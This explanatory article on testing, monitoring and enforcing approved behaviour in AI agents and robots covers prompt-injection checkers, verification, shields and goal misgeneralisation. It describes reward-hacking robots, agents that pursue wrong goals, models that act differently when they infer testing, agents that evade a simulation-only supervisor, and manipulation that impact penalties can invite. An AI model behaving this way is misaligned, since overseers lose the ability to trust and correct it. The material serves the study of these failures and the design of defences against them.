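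That benchmark, Agent-Sentry Bench, contains 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful attacks across seven agents. Sequeira and Iqbal also tested the system on 126 harmless runs and 544 attacks from the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks. The percentages below are averages over the seven agents.

| Layer 1 | Tested on | Fitted on | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Agent-Sentry Bench | Other runs from the same benchmark | 96.4% | 96.8% |
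| Rules | Agent-Sentry Bench | Other runs from the same benchmark | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| XGBoost | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Other runs from the same benchmarks, plus a tenth of Agent-Sentry Bench | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Rules | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Other runs from the same benchmarks | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Rules | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The test runs themselves | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| XGBoost | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Agent-Sentry Bench only | 64.4% | 90.9% |
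| Rules | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Agent-Sentry Bench only | 79.1% | 95.0% |

The abstract reports that Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of successful injections and allows 95.1% of harmless runs. The introduction gives the second figure as 95.4%, but the results table supports 95.1%. More importantly, both figures in the abstract come from rules fitted and tested on the same runs. Sequeira and Iqbal did this to match rival systems, whose policies also draw on the whole benchmark. This makes the comparison fairer, but 87.1% blocked and 93.2% allowed are better estimates for new runs. Even these are rough, because the shopping agent had only 11 harmless runs, so one run changes the share it allows by nine percentage points.

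On Agent-Sentry Bench, the XGBoost version settled 96.1% of actions in Layer 1 and 0.8% with the allowlist, leaving 3.1% for the judge. The version with rules sent 31.0% to the judge. With a carefully tuned prompt, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of harmless runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as good as the full system, but with an untuned prompt it allowed 82.0% and blocked 75.5%. The main advantages of the layers are therefore speed (0.07 seconds per run on average, against 2.4 for the judge alone) and less reliance on a model that attackers can manipulate.

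Agent-Sentry is only partly an allowlist, because both versions of Layer 1 learn from known attacks and the rule-based version allows a call if none of its rules applies. A system that refused by default would block that call or send it to the judge. More generally, an adversary can make harmful behaviour resemble approved behaviour, so a match is weaker evidence when someone has a reason to deceive the checker.

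### The base-rate problem

Even at the headline rates, most alarms would be false if bad runs were rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's next 10,000 runs are bad. A checker that blocks 94.3% of bad runs catches about 9. It also flags 4.9% of the 9,990 good runs, or about 490, so only about one alarm in 53 is real. If a person needs three minutes to review each alarm, finding the 9 bad runs takes about 25 hours. If the checker blocks runs without review, it interrupts about 490 legitimate tasks.

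In general, if a fraction π of runs are bad, the share of alarms that are real is

(detection rate × π) / (detection rate × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π)).

On unseen runs, the detection rate is 93.2% and the false-alarm rate is 12.9%. At those rates, the same 10,000 runs would produce about 1,290 false alarms. Catching every bad run would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

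A second check on the flagged runs can reduce false alarms. If it had the same headline rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, the two together would still catch about 9 bad runs, with only 24 false alarms. But two checkers that read the same description are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A person who looks at the raw trace, or a sensor that the first checker did not use, is more likely to give an independent result.

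The owners could instead limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged runs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values and flagging the k smallest, for the largest k at which the kth p-value is at most qk/m. Here m is the number of runs and q is the permitted share of false alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, the procedure keeps this share at or below q on average. To flag 10 runs out of 10,000 with q = 10%, the tenth p-value must be at most 0.0001. With n calibration runs, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the owners would need at least 9,999 calibration runs. With 199, no p-value can be below 0.005.

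### Comparing whole policies over many runs

A policy can pass every check on individual runs and still behave differently from the one the owners approved. Suppose the approved robot spends an average of two seconds on the lift threshold per ride, and a retrained one spends nine. Every ride stays within the ten-second limit, but over 40 rides a day the retrained robot holds up the lift for nearly five minutes longer. To detect this, the checker has to score the policy over many runs and compare that score with those of acceptable policies.

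Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, test this kind of comparison on language models. Some companies promise not to train their models on documents that users supply, and Chen and colleagues ask whether an outside auditor could detect a breach. The auditor puts a marker in some documents and gives feedback that favours an unusual style of answer when the marker is present. If the company trains on the documents, the model should become slightly more inclined to use that style when it sees a marker. The score for a policy is the average, over many test documents, of

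log P(style | document with marker) − log P(style | document without marker).

For each of two datasets, they trained 100 policies, 50 without the documents and 50 with them. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the 50 compliant scores, which fixes the false-alarm rate at about 10%. On the question-answering dataset, 67% of the violating policies scored above the threshold (90% confidence interval 33% to 77%), and the remaining third could not be told apart from compliant ones. On a dataset of meeting summaries, 60% scored above it. The average score on the question-answering dataset was only about 0.08, which means the style was roughly 8% more likely. An effect this small would be very hard to detect in a single answer, but it can show up in an average.

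The base-rate problem applies to policies as well. Half the policies in the experiment were in violation, and 87% of the alarms were correct. If 1% of policies were in violation, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about 6% of alarms correct. The test also looks for one effect that the auditor planted, which is easier than finding an unknown fault.

To use this method on the delivery robot, the owners would need a reference group of acceptable policies, perhaps trained from different random seeds, and a score such as average time on the lift threshold. The conformal formula requires at least 19 reference policies for a 5% false-alarm target. A thousand runs of one approved policy are no substitute, because they do not show how much acceptable policies differ.

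The owners might instead combine the p-values of many runs of the new policy to test whether those runs come from the same distribution as the approved policy's. Fisher's method, a standard way to do this, adds up −2 log p over the runs and rejects the policy if the total is too large. But Bates and colleagues show that it rejects unchanged policies too often when all the p-values rely on one calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new run looks more unusual than it should, and the errors add up instead of averaging out. With three times as many new runs as calibration runs, such as 597 and 199, a test meant to reject an unchanged policy 5% of the time rejects it about 20.5% of the time. The rate approaches 50% as the number of new runs grows and the calibration set stays the same. The owners can correct this by raising the cut-off for the total to allow for the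 size of the calibration set.

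## What a passed check shows before deployment

Suppose the delivery robot's owners test the finished policy on 3,000 runs, and every run matches the library. How much this shows about the robot's future behaviour depends on how the owners chose the runs, but it does not establish that the robot will behave as approved.

### The rule of three

Let p be the true share of runs that contain a deviation. The calculation that Benton and colleagues used on their motion primitives also gives an upper limit on p. After n independent clean runs, the 95% limit is the value for which

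(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1%. A limit of one in a million would require three million clean runs, or more than 200 years of lift rides at 40 a day.

Runs that resemble each other provide less evidence than independent runs. If the owners plan 100 trips and repeat each one 30 times in a simulator, and the policy does nearly the same thing on each repeat, the evidence is closer to that from 100 independent runs than from 3,000, and the limit is nearer 3%.

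The test runs also have to represent the robot's real work. If 30 of the 3,000 runs had a wheelchair user in the lift, the limit on the deviation rate for such rides is about 10%. And if 5% of real trips take place in conditions that the tests left out, such as evenings when the cleaners wedge doors open, the robot could deviate on all of them, and its overall rate could be just over 5% despite the clean tests.

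The limit covers only deviations that the check can detect. If the check detects half of them, the limit on the true rate doubles to 0.2%. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A policy that deviates on 0.1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing a check of 3,000 runs. If the owners keep retraining the policy without improving it, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is about 64%. They should keep a record of failed attempts and test the chosen version again on fresh runs.

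### Why nobody can test every situation

Even a simple robot can encounter far too many situations to test. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) trained a small wheeled robot whose network has only nine inputs: seven distance readings from a laser scanner, plus the distance and direction of its target. If each input could take just 100 values, there would be 100⁹ = 10¹⁸ combinations. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 32,000 years.

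That covers only single decisions. The robot chooses among three actions, so ten decisions in a row allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences from each starting point, even if nothing else in the room moves. If the robot uses a camera, a single colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than 10¹¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Engineers call this growth state-space explosion.

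A coarse description map does not solve the problem, because the network receives the raw readings and may act differently on two inputs that share a description. The owners could test all 40 descriptions in the earlier example and still miss such a difference.

Testers can instead search for rule violations, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification. For example, an optimiser can vary the starting position, keep the runs that came closest to breaking a rule, and vary those further. A single violation shows that the policy can break the rule, but finding none does not prove that it never will. The rule of three does not apply to these runs, because the search did not sample them from normal use. The owners can do both kinds of testing, but should report the results separately.

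### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated region. Take an invented network that sets the delivery robot's speed, in metres per second, from the distance x in metres to the nearest person. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1), h₂ = max(0, x − 3), speed = 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂.

The robot stands still if someone is within a metre, and its speed rises to 1 metre per second as the distance grows to three metres. Suppose the owners require a speed below 0.05 whenever someone is within 1.2 metres. As Corsi and colleagues explain, the standard procedure is to look for an input that breaks the requirement:

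1. State the region of inputs: 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.2.
2. State the opposite of the required property: speed ≥ 0.05.
3. Have a solver search for an input that satisfies both. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that follows a straight line. The solver can therefore split the network into four cases, each with simple linear equations. The cases with h₂ on need x > 3, which is outside the region. With both units off, the speed is 0. With only h₁ on, the speed is 0.5(x − 1), which reaches 0.05 at x = 1.1.
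4. Read the answer. Here the solver returns "satisfiable" with a counterexample such as x = 1.1, so the network breaks the requirement.

If the owners reduce the region to distances of up to 1 metre, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means the property holds for all of the infinitely many distances in the region. Tests at 0.5, 0.8 and 1 metre would have passed for both the original and the reduced region, and would have missed the fault at 1.1 metres.

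The method becomes much harder as networks grow. With 64 such units, there are up to 2⁶⁴ on-off patterns, or about 18 billion billion. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, but their running time can still rise steeply. In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues considered it too difficult in general to give guarantees over a continuous range of inputs. They worked with small networks, and for one that steers aircraft away from collisions, they reduced the range of inputs they had to check.

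Manganaris and colleagues found that scale still limits verification. Many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks with simple units like those above. The most capable robot policies increasingly use transformers (the architecture behind language models) or diffusion models (which produce an action by gradually removing noise). Researchers have only begun to verify such policies.

### Proofs about whole runs

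The speed example concerns a single decision. To prove that the robot never stands in the lift doorway for more than ten seconds, the owners also need a model of how the robot, the doors and the people move after each decision.

A common method is reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach from a set of starting states. The exact set is usually too complicated, so the method uses a simpler shape that contains it, and the excess can build up. Suppose a robot starts within 5 centimetres of the middle of its path, and each step of the calculation adds 1 centimetre of uncertainty to each side. After 20 steps, the computed range extends 25 centimetres to each side. If a wall is 20 centimetres from the middle of the path, the method cannot prove that the robot will miss it, even if the robot would drive straight.

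Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have mostly demonstrated this approach on small simulated systems, such as simple drones and simplified cars, for which they had accurate models. If the model is wrong, the proof may not apply to the real robot, as with the worn wheel in the funnel example.

Another option is a barrier function, which assigns each state a number. The number is negative in safe states and never rises above zero if the system starts safe, so zero marks a boundary the system does not cross, like the edge of a funnel. Engineers can train a network to represent this function from recorded runs without an explicit model, which scales better. However, the trained function may fail between the recorded states, so they have to verify it too. A barrier function also proves a narrower property, such as staying in a safe region.

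A policy can be proved to meet a specification that is itself wrong. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to its charging station. With no other task, it can satisfy this rule by never leaving. Even if the delivery robot is proved never to spend more than ten seconds at a time in the lift doorway, it could still leave after nine seconds and come straight back. If the owners verify an extracted decision tree instead of the network, the proof applies to the network only where the two agree.

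### The scenario-based programming study

The 2022 study by Corsi and colleagues allows a direct comparison between test runs and proofs. Its robot, a Turtlebot3, had to reach a target without a map by moving forward or turning 30 degrees left or right. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced policies that usually reached the target but wasted time by turning back and forth on the spot, turning more than 180 degrees when the other direction was shorter, and turning when the target was straight ahead and the way was clear.

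Corsi and colleagues wrote rules against these habits using scenario-based programming, in which engineers write each wanted or unwanted behaviour as a small separate program called a scenario. A scenario can request events, block them or wait for them. An event can occur only if at least one scenario requests it and none blocks it. For example, after a left turn, one scenario blocks right turns until the robot has moved forward.

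During training, the policy could still choose a blocked action, but each such choice added to a cost. In its basic form, the training objective was

J − Σ λₖ(Cₖ − dₖ),

where J is the expected reward, Cₖ is the expected number of violations of rule k in a run, and dₖ is the number allowed. The weight λₖ rises while there are too many violations. Corsi and colleagues also capped the combined weight of the rules, so that training did not sacrifice the main task to them.

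In simulation, the average success rate rose from about 87% to 95%. The three bad habits, which had occurred about 13, 3 and 17 times per run under ordinary training, almost disappeared. Corsi and colleagues then took 120 networks with success rates of at least 85%, half from each kind of training, and examined them with Marabou, a program for verifying neural networks. They allowed up to 36 hours per question.

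| Rule | Training | Violation found | Rule proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | Ordinary | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | With rules | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| No turns over 180 degrees | Ordinary | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| | With rules | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| No turning when the way is clear | Ordinary | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | With rules | 9 | 34 | 17 |

Training with rules helped a great deal, but 22 of the 60 networks could still turn back and forth, though this had almost vanished from the simulated runs. At most 34 of the 60 provably obeyed all three rules. Timeouts, which don't count as passes, are probably more common among the rule-trained networks because a solver can stop at the first violation it finds, whereas a proof has to cover the whole region.

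A violation in the table means at least one input triggers it, so the table does not show how often that would happen. The solver's search may also include combinations of laser readings that no real room would produce. Some of the 22 networks might therefore never break the rule in use.

In their introduction, Corsi and colleagues claim that verification proved their method "generates safe agents to deploy in *any* environment". This claim goes well beyond their results, and they acknowledge in their limitations section that the method does not fully guarantee safety. The three rules concern wasted movement, so a network that obeyed all of them could still drive into a wall.

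### Different goals behind the same behaviour

Outside the conditions that the tests or proofs cover, the robot's behaviour depends on what the policy has learned, and policies that have learned different things can produce the same test results. Suppose everyone who steps in front of the delivery robot during testing wears a yellow safety vest. A policy that stops for people and a policy that stops for yellow vests would both pass every run.

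*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines this ambiguity formally. A goal is represented as a function that scores outcomes, and training is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of best policies under every condition available in training. If the two goals differ sharply under other conditions, a training method that can produce any policy optimal in training may produce one that follows the wrong goal under those other conditions. Tests under the training conditions cannot reveal which goal the policy has learned. The proof shows only that this failure is possible, not how likely it is, and real training methods favour some policies over others.

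Friedl and colleagues mainly study how to train AI systems to answer questions honestly. In one example, a system learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It may learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. A similar ambiguity arises if a library's owners also train the policy on human approval of the library's entries, because the policy may learn to do whatever reviewers accept.

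Bayes' rule shows how much a test can help. For two possible goals, A and B,

odds of A after the test = odds of A before the test × P(trace | A) / P(trace | B).

If everyone wears a vest, both goals make the same traces equally likely. The likelihood ratio is 1 on every run, so the odds after 3,000 runs are the same as at the start. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rule to infer an agent's goal from its traces. It also separates the differences between goals that matter from those that don't. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged everywhere, so no test could detect the change, and there is no need to detect it. Tests are useful when two goals would lead to different behaviour in some situation.

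### Changes to the tests that separate goals

Langosco and colleagues studied what they call goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and still went to the end of the level.

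The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation, and distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the goal people set is a poor stand-in for the one they want. The delivery robot's goal was misspecified, because parking in the lift doorway improved its reward. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct, and the agent lost reward by missing the coin.

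*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a more recent example. A language-model agent had to collect a key to open a door, and it did so every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The table shows how this and other changes separated goals that had previously led to the same behaviour.

| Goals that agreed before the change | Change to the test | Result |
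|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin, or go right | Move the coin | The agent usually went right |
| Go right, or reach the end wall | Let the agent pass through the wall | It continued to the right all 114 times it reached the wall |
| Reach a diagonal line, or reach something yellow | Offer a red line and a yellow gem | It chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Open chests, or collect keys | Supply twice as many keys as chests instead of half as many | It often collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
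| Collect a key when needed, or collect keys anyway | Remove the locked door | The key still influenced the language-model agent |

In each case, the change separates two things that had always appeared together. For the delivery robot, the testers could use a dummy without a vest, and then a vest on a coat stand. A policy that stops for people should stop for the dummy and drive past the coat stand, while one that stops for vests would do the reverse.

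A success rate can hide the difference even after such a change. In *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent heading right often runs into the coin by accident, so the small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

Suppose an agent that seeks the coin collects it 95% of the time, and one that always goes right collects it 55% of the time. Seeing an agent collect the coin once then multiplies the odds that it is seeking the coin, rather than going right, by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. If the testers put the coin on a side path, where an agent that goes right would reach it only 5% of the time, seeing the coin collected once multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

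The same kind of variety can help during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere.

However, a small amount of variety is not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels that separated the intended goal from a substitute. With standard training, the mouse followed the substitute in two kinds of maze until about 10% of levels separated the goals, while 1% was enough in the third.

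Rare situations cause the same difficulty in testing. If only one run in 10,000 separates the goals, 3,000 random runs have a 74% chance of including none that do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made such situations more common in training by favouring levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. This usually helped, but in the maze with keys and chests, one version of the method did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible score poorly. Testers could also look for situations where a finished policy has high regret, as long as they can reliably score its performance on the intended goal.

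The policy's training history can suggest what to test. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, with either one goal or two different goals in succession. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 pairings, with 100 runs per pairing. In about 90% of the pairings held back from fitting, a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained directly.

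Agents often kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the delivery robot's developers first trained it to follow a yellow floor line and later rewarded only deliveries, the owners should test whether it is still drawn to yellow lines. Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem favoured colour. The owners therefore shouldn't assume they know which feature a policy has learned to follow.

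Some current models also behave differently when they infer that they are being tested, so even a well-chosen change may not show what they would do in ordinary use.

### The limited claim that a pass supports

None of this makes a pass worthless. If future runs come from the same conditions as the test runs, the 3/n limit holds whatever goal the policy has learned. In a warehouse where everyone has to wear a yellow vest, a robot that stops only for vests would continue to pass. It becomes dangerous when a visitor arrives without one. The owners can therefore make a useful claim without identifying the goal, provided that they state the conditions. For example:

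> Version 12 of the policy completed 3,000 independent trips, sampled from weekday jobs in this building between January and March. The check found no deviation from version 4 of the library. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.1% of such trips contain a deviation that the check can detect.

A claim based on a proof needs the same care. For the speed network, the claim would be that this version commands zero speed whenever the measured distance to the nearest person is between 0 and 1 metre. It would not cover a faulty distance sensor or slippery brakes. Whether claims like these are enough for certification also depends on what harm a deviation could cause.

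The main weakness of a limited claim is that people may not know which conditions matter. The owners might record the building, the hours and the software version without noticing that everyone wore a vest. Sampling from real work includes such conditions automatically, but the claim can fail without warning when one of them changes. Before relying on a pass, the owners should look through the test logs and videos for anything that never varied, such as clothing, lighting or the people involved. They can then vary it in further tests or add it to the stated conditions.

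## Enforcing the library during training and operation

Tests and proofs do not cover every situation, so the owners may want the checker to block or replace unapproved actions before they take effect. A false alarm then interrupts a delivery. Enforcement also changes the trace, which now contains only actions the checker accepted or substituted. If the checker intervenes during training, it also affects what the policy learns.

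### Masking unapproved actions

A policy network usually gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The standard implementation of action masking, which *Gym-μRTS* (2021) describes for a strategy game, replaces the score of every disallowed action with a large negative number before this conversion. The probabilities of the disallowed actions then fall almost to zero, and those of the allowed actions rise in proportion.

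Suppose the delivery robot is in the lift doorway, and its policy gives a 60% probability to standing still, 30% to driving in and 10% to backing out. If the mask removes standing still, the probability of driving in rises to 0.3/0.4 = 75% and that of backing out to 0.1/0.4 = 25%.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give a theoretical justification for training with a mask. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) reports that when a network trained without a mask learns to avoid an action where it is invalid, the avoidance can spread to unvisited states where the action is valid.

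However, masking also sets the training signal for the masked score to zero, so training does not directly reduce the robot's 60% preference for standing in the doorway. This hardly matters in a game, where the rules never allow an invalid move, but a robot can take an unapproved action as soon as the mask is removed.

### How a shield works out the permitted actions

A mask that considers only the next step can let the robot into a position from which every continuation breaks a rule. A shield looks further ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one before training begins:

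1. Write the safety rule as an automaton that follows the run and enters an error state if the run breaks the rule.
2. Write a simplified model of the environment that includes everything the environment might do.
3. Combine the two into a game between the policy, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses among the events in the model. The policy loses if the run ever reaches the error state.
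4. Find the winning region, which is the set of states from which the policy can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. To do this, start with all the safe states, remove any state where no action is certain to lead to a state still in the set, and repeat until nothing changes.
5. In each remaining state, permit exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

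Take an invented floor of eight cells, with a stairwell in one corner.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dry | wet | wet | stairwell |
| B | dry | dry | dry | dry |

The robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell. On a wet cell, it may slide one cell to the right instead, whatever it tries to do. The rule is that it must never enter the stairwell.

The calculation starts with the seven other cells. It removes A3, because the robot might slide from there into the stairwell. It then removes A2, because the robot might slide from there into A3. The robot can safely stay put in each of the five remaining cells, so the calculation stops.

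| Cell | Permitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | stay, down | right |
| B1 | stay, up, right | none |
| B2 | stay, left, right | up |
| B3 | stay, left, right | up |
| B4 | stay, left | up |

Checking only the next step would allow the robot to move up from B2 to A2, because A2 is not the stairwell. Two slides could then send it down the stairs. The shield blocks the move while the robot still has a safe alternative.

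Looking ahead also helps a shield enforce rules about time. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank. Its valve lets in up to two litres a second and, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds, so their shield prevents it from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. In another of their experiments, a simulated car learned to drive around a block faster with a shield and never crashed. Without one, it was still crashing at the end of training.

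A shield of this kind forbids only what could break the rule, so with a rule about stairwells it works as a blocklist. To enforce a library, the owners can build the automaton in step 1 from the library itself, with an error state for anything that fits no entry. The winning region then contains the states from which the robot can always continue with some approved behaviour. This may be too strict. If, in the model, passengers can block both ways out of the doorway for longer than the ten-second limit, the shield will never let the robot use the lift.

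### Accepting a small risk

One way to relax the shield is to use probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a tool that permits an action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold. The risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′), summed over the possible next states s′,

where p(s′) is the probability of eventually breaking the rule from s′ if the policy makes the safest choices from then on.

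Suppose the robot slides 10% of the time on a wet cell. From A3, its safest action is to move down, which still leaves a 10% chance of sliding into the stairwell. From A2, it has a 10% chance of sliding to A3 and then a 10% chance of falling, or 1% overall. With a 5% threshold, the shield now permits moving up from B2 but still blocks it from B3. If the robot slides into A3, no action meets the threshold, so the shield permits only moving down, the least risky action.

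The threshold applies to each action, so the risks add up over a day's work. If the robot makes 100 upward moves from B2, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, even if it always leaves the wet floor as soon as it can.

Pranger and Könighofer tested their tool on a grid with slippery tiles next to lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, it had few such accidents.

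These guarantees depend on how accurate the model is. Someone has to write the model and a function that translates the robot's sensor readings into the model's states. That function is a description map, so the shield cannot act on any distinction the function leaves out. The tool also has to list every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small models.

If the environment does something the model rules out, the original construction treats the policy as having won the game, and the shield permits every action from then on. A shield that enforces an allowlist should instead hand control to a fallback, although choosing a fallback for a state that nobody modelled is a separate problem.

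### Switching to a fallback

A shield can also check the action the policy chooses and replace it only if it is unsafe. This version works with any learning algorithm and with a policy that is already trained. Pranger and Könighofer let the user choose the replacement, which can be a fixed action such as braking, the permitted action with the lowest risk, or the permitted action that the policy rates highest.

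The system must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared needs v²/2a = 1 metre to stop. If the checker takes 0.2 seconds to react, the robot travels another 0.2 metres before it brakes, so the checker must detect the problem at least 1.2 metres away.

Backing out of the lift doorway to a bay takes several steps, so this fallback needs its own library entry, with its own starting conditions and tests. A funnel like those in the earlier section is useful here because it defines the states from which the backing-out controller is sure to work.

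The owners also have to decide when the policy gets control back. If the policy regains control as soon as the robot leaves the doorway, it may drive the robot straight back in. The owners could require the robot to reach the bay first and then wait for the next lift.

### Penalties for unlisted effects

A penalty reduces the reward for an unapproved action during training but leaves the action available. If parking in the doorway saves three minutes, worth one point each, a two-point penalty will not stop the robot from parking there. A much larger penalty might teach it to avoid the lift altogether. In either case, nothing blocks the action after training.

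In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a penalty on effects, which he called whitelisting. It addresses a standard problem: an agent that earns reward only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, and its designers cannot list everything it might break. Turner therefore lists the acceptable changes and penalises the rest:

1. The agent divides its surroundings into objects and, for each object, keeps a probability for every class it might belong to.
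2. After each step, it works out how much probability has moved from one class to another.
3. If that transition is on the list, the change is free. Otherwise, the agent loses reward in proportion to the probability that moved.

Suppose the agent's estimate of the probability that a vase is intact falls from 90% to 20%, and its estimate that the vase is broken rises from 10% to 80%. The agent is penalised for the full shift of 0.7 from "intact" to "broken" unless the list permits breaking vases. The list comes from examples, such as videos, of acceptable changes.

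Transitions have a direction, so the list can permit mending a vase but not breaking one. They also combine, so if a parcel may become an opened parcel, and an opened parcel may become waste, the list permits turning parcels into waste.

Turner tested the idea in 100 random grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects, while the whitelisting agent broke almost none. When Turner made object recognition noisier, the whitelisting agent began to fail some levels, up to about ten at the highest noise. These worlds were tiny, at most five cells by five, and the agent had a suitable set of classes from the start.

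A list of classes generalises poorly between similar transitions. Permission to open a lift door does not cover a cupboard door if the two belong to different classes. Turner's suggested remedy is to represent each object as a point in a learned space where similar objects are close together. For an observed change from z₁ to z₂, the agent then measures the distance to the nearest approved change:

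min over approved changes (a, b) of d(z₁, a) + d(z₂, b).

This distance rule has the same weakness as those used for matching. A parcel that someone has opened and one that the robot has torn may be close together in the space, though only one is acceptable.

Some harmful effects don't change an object's class. One example, from Turner, is passing a magnet over a hard drive. The doorway incident is another, because opening the lift doors is an approved change and the robot then only stops them from closing.

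### Clinginess and the inaction baseline

The penalty also applies to changes that other people make. If a colleague takes apart an old desk and "desk to scrap wood" is not on the list, the robot loses reward, so it has an incentive to interfere. Turner calls this clinginess. In the extreme case, the robot might do best by locking every object in place. Critics considered this the most damaging objection, because adding a safeguard to a well-behaved system should not make it misbehave.

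One reply is to measure changes against an inaction baseline, so that the agent is penalised only for changes that would not have happened if it had done nothing. If the colleague was going to dismantle the desk anyway, the robot receives no penalty. The baseline requires a definition of "doing nothing", which is easy for a robot in a bay but harder for one halfway through a lift door. It also requires a model that can predict what would have happened without the robot, including what people would have done.

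Even with an accurate prediction, the robot can be blamed for other people's choices. If the robot moves a vase to a table and somebody then decides to smash it, the robot is held responsible because the vase would have survived had the robot done nothing. In a follow-up, Turner tried to separate the agent's own effects from those of other people's choices by simulating each step of the agent's plan twice, once with the agent stopping just before that step and once with it stopping just after. The method penalises effects that appear only in the second simulation and also occur at the same time in the actual outcome.

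This version assumes that the agent can identify everyone involved and predict their behaviour perfectly. It also lets the agent gain by threatening or manipulating people into causing the damage, because the agent is no longer penalised for what they choose to do. Turner concluded that a simple solution that avoids judging which kinds of influence are acceptable was less likely than he had hoped.

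He also doubted that whitelisting would remain reliable in highly capable systems, though he expected it to help in the nearer term. A capable agent could make a change so slowly that the penalty dismissed it as noise, or start a change and look away before it finished. It might also start to see a floor as a collection of tiles, so that pulling one up no longer counted as breaking the floor. Critics added that, under strong optimisation, any measure of impact may produce plans that score well but still do harm.

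Turner has since attached a warning to the proposal because it treats a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. He now considers this a misconception and says that reward only shapes the policy during training. Using a penalty or a shield therefore does not by itself establish what the policy learns.

### What a policy learns when a checker changes its actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the answer depends on the learning algorithm. They compare four:

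- **Q-learning** estimates an action's value as r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The maximum includes actions that the checker would block, so the algorithm learns the policy that would be best without a checker.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses a next action drawn from the policy before the checker changes it, and reaches the same result.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action that actually took place. It takes later interventions into account, but not an intervention on the current action.
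- **Evolution strategies** try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, so they adapt to everything the checker does.

In one experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing it honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

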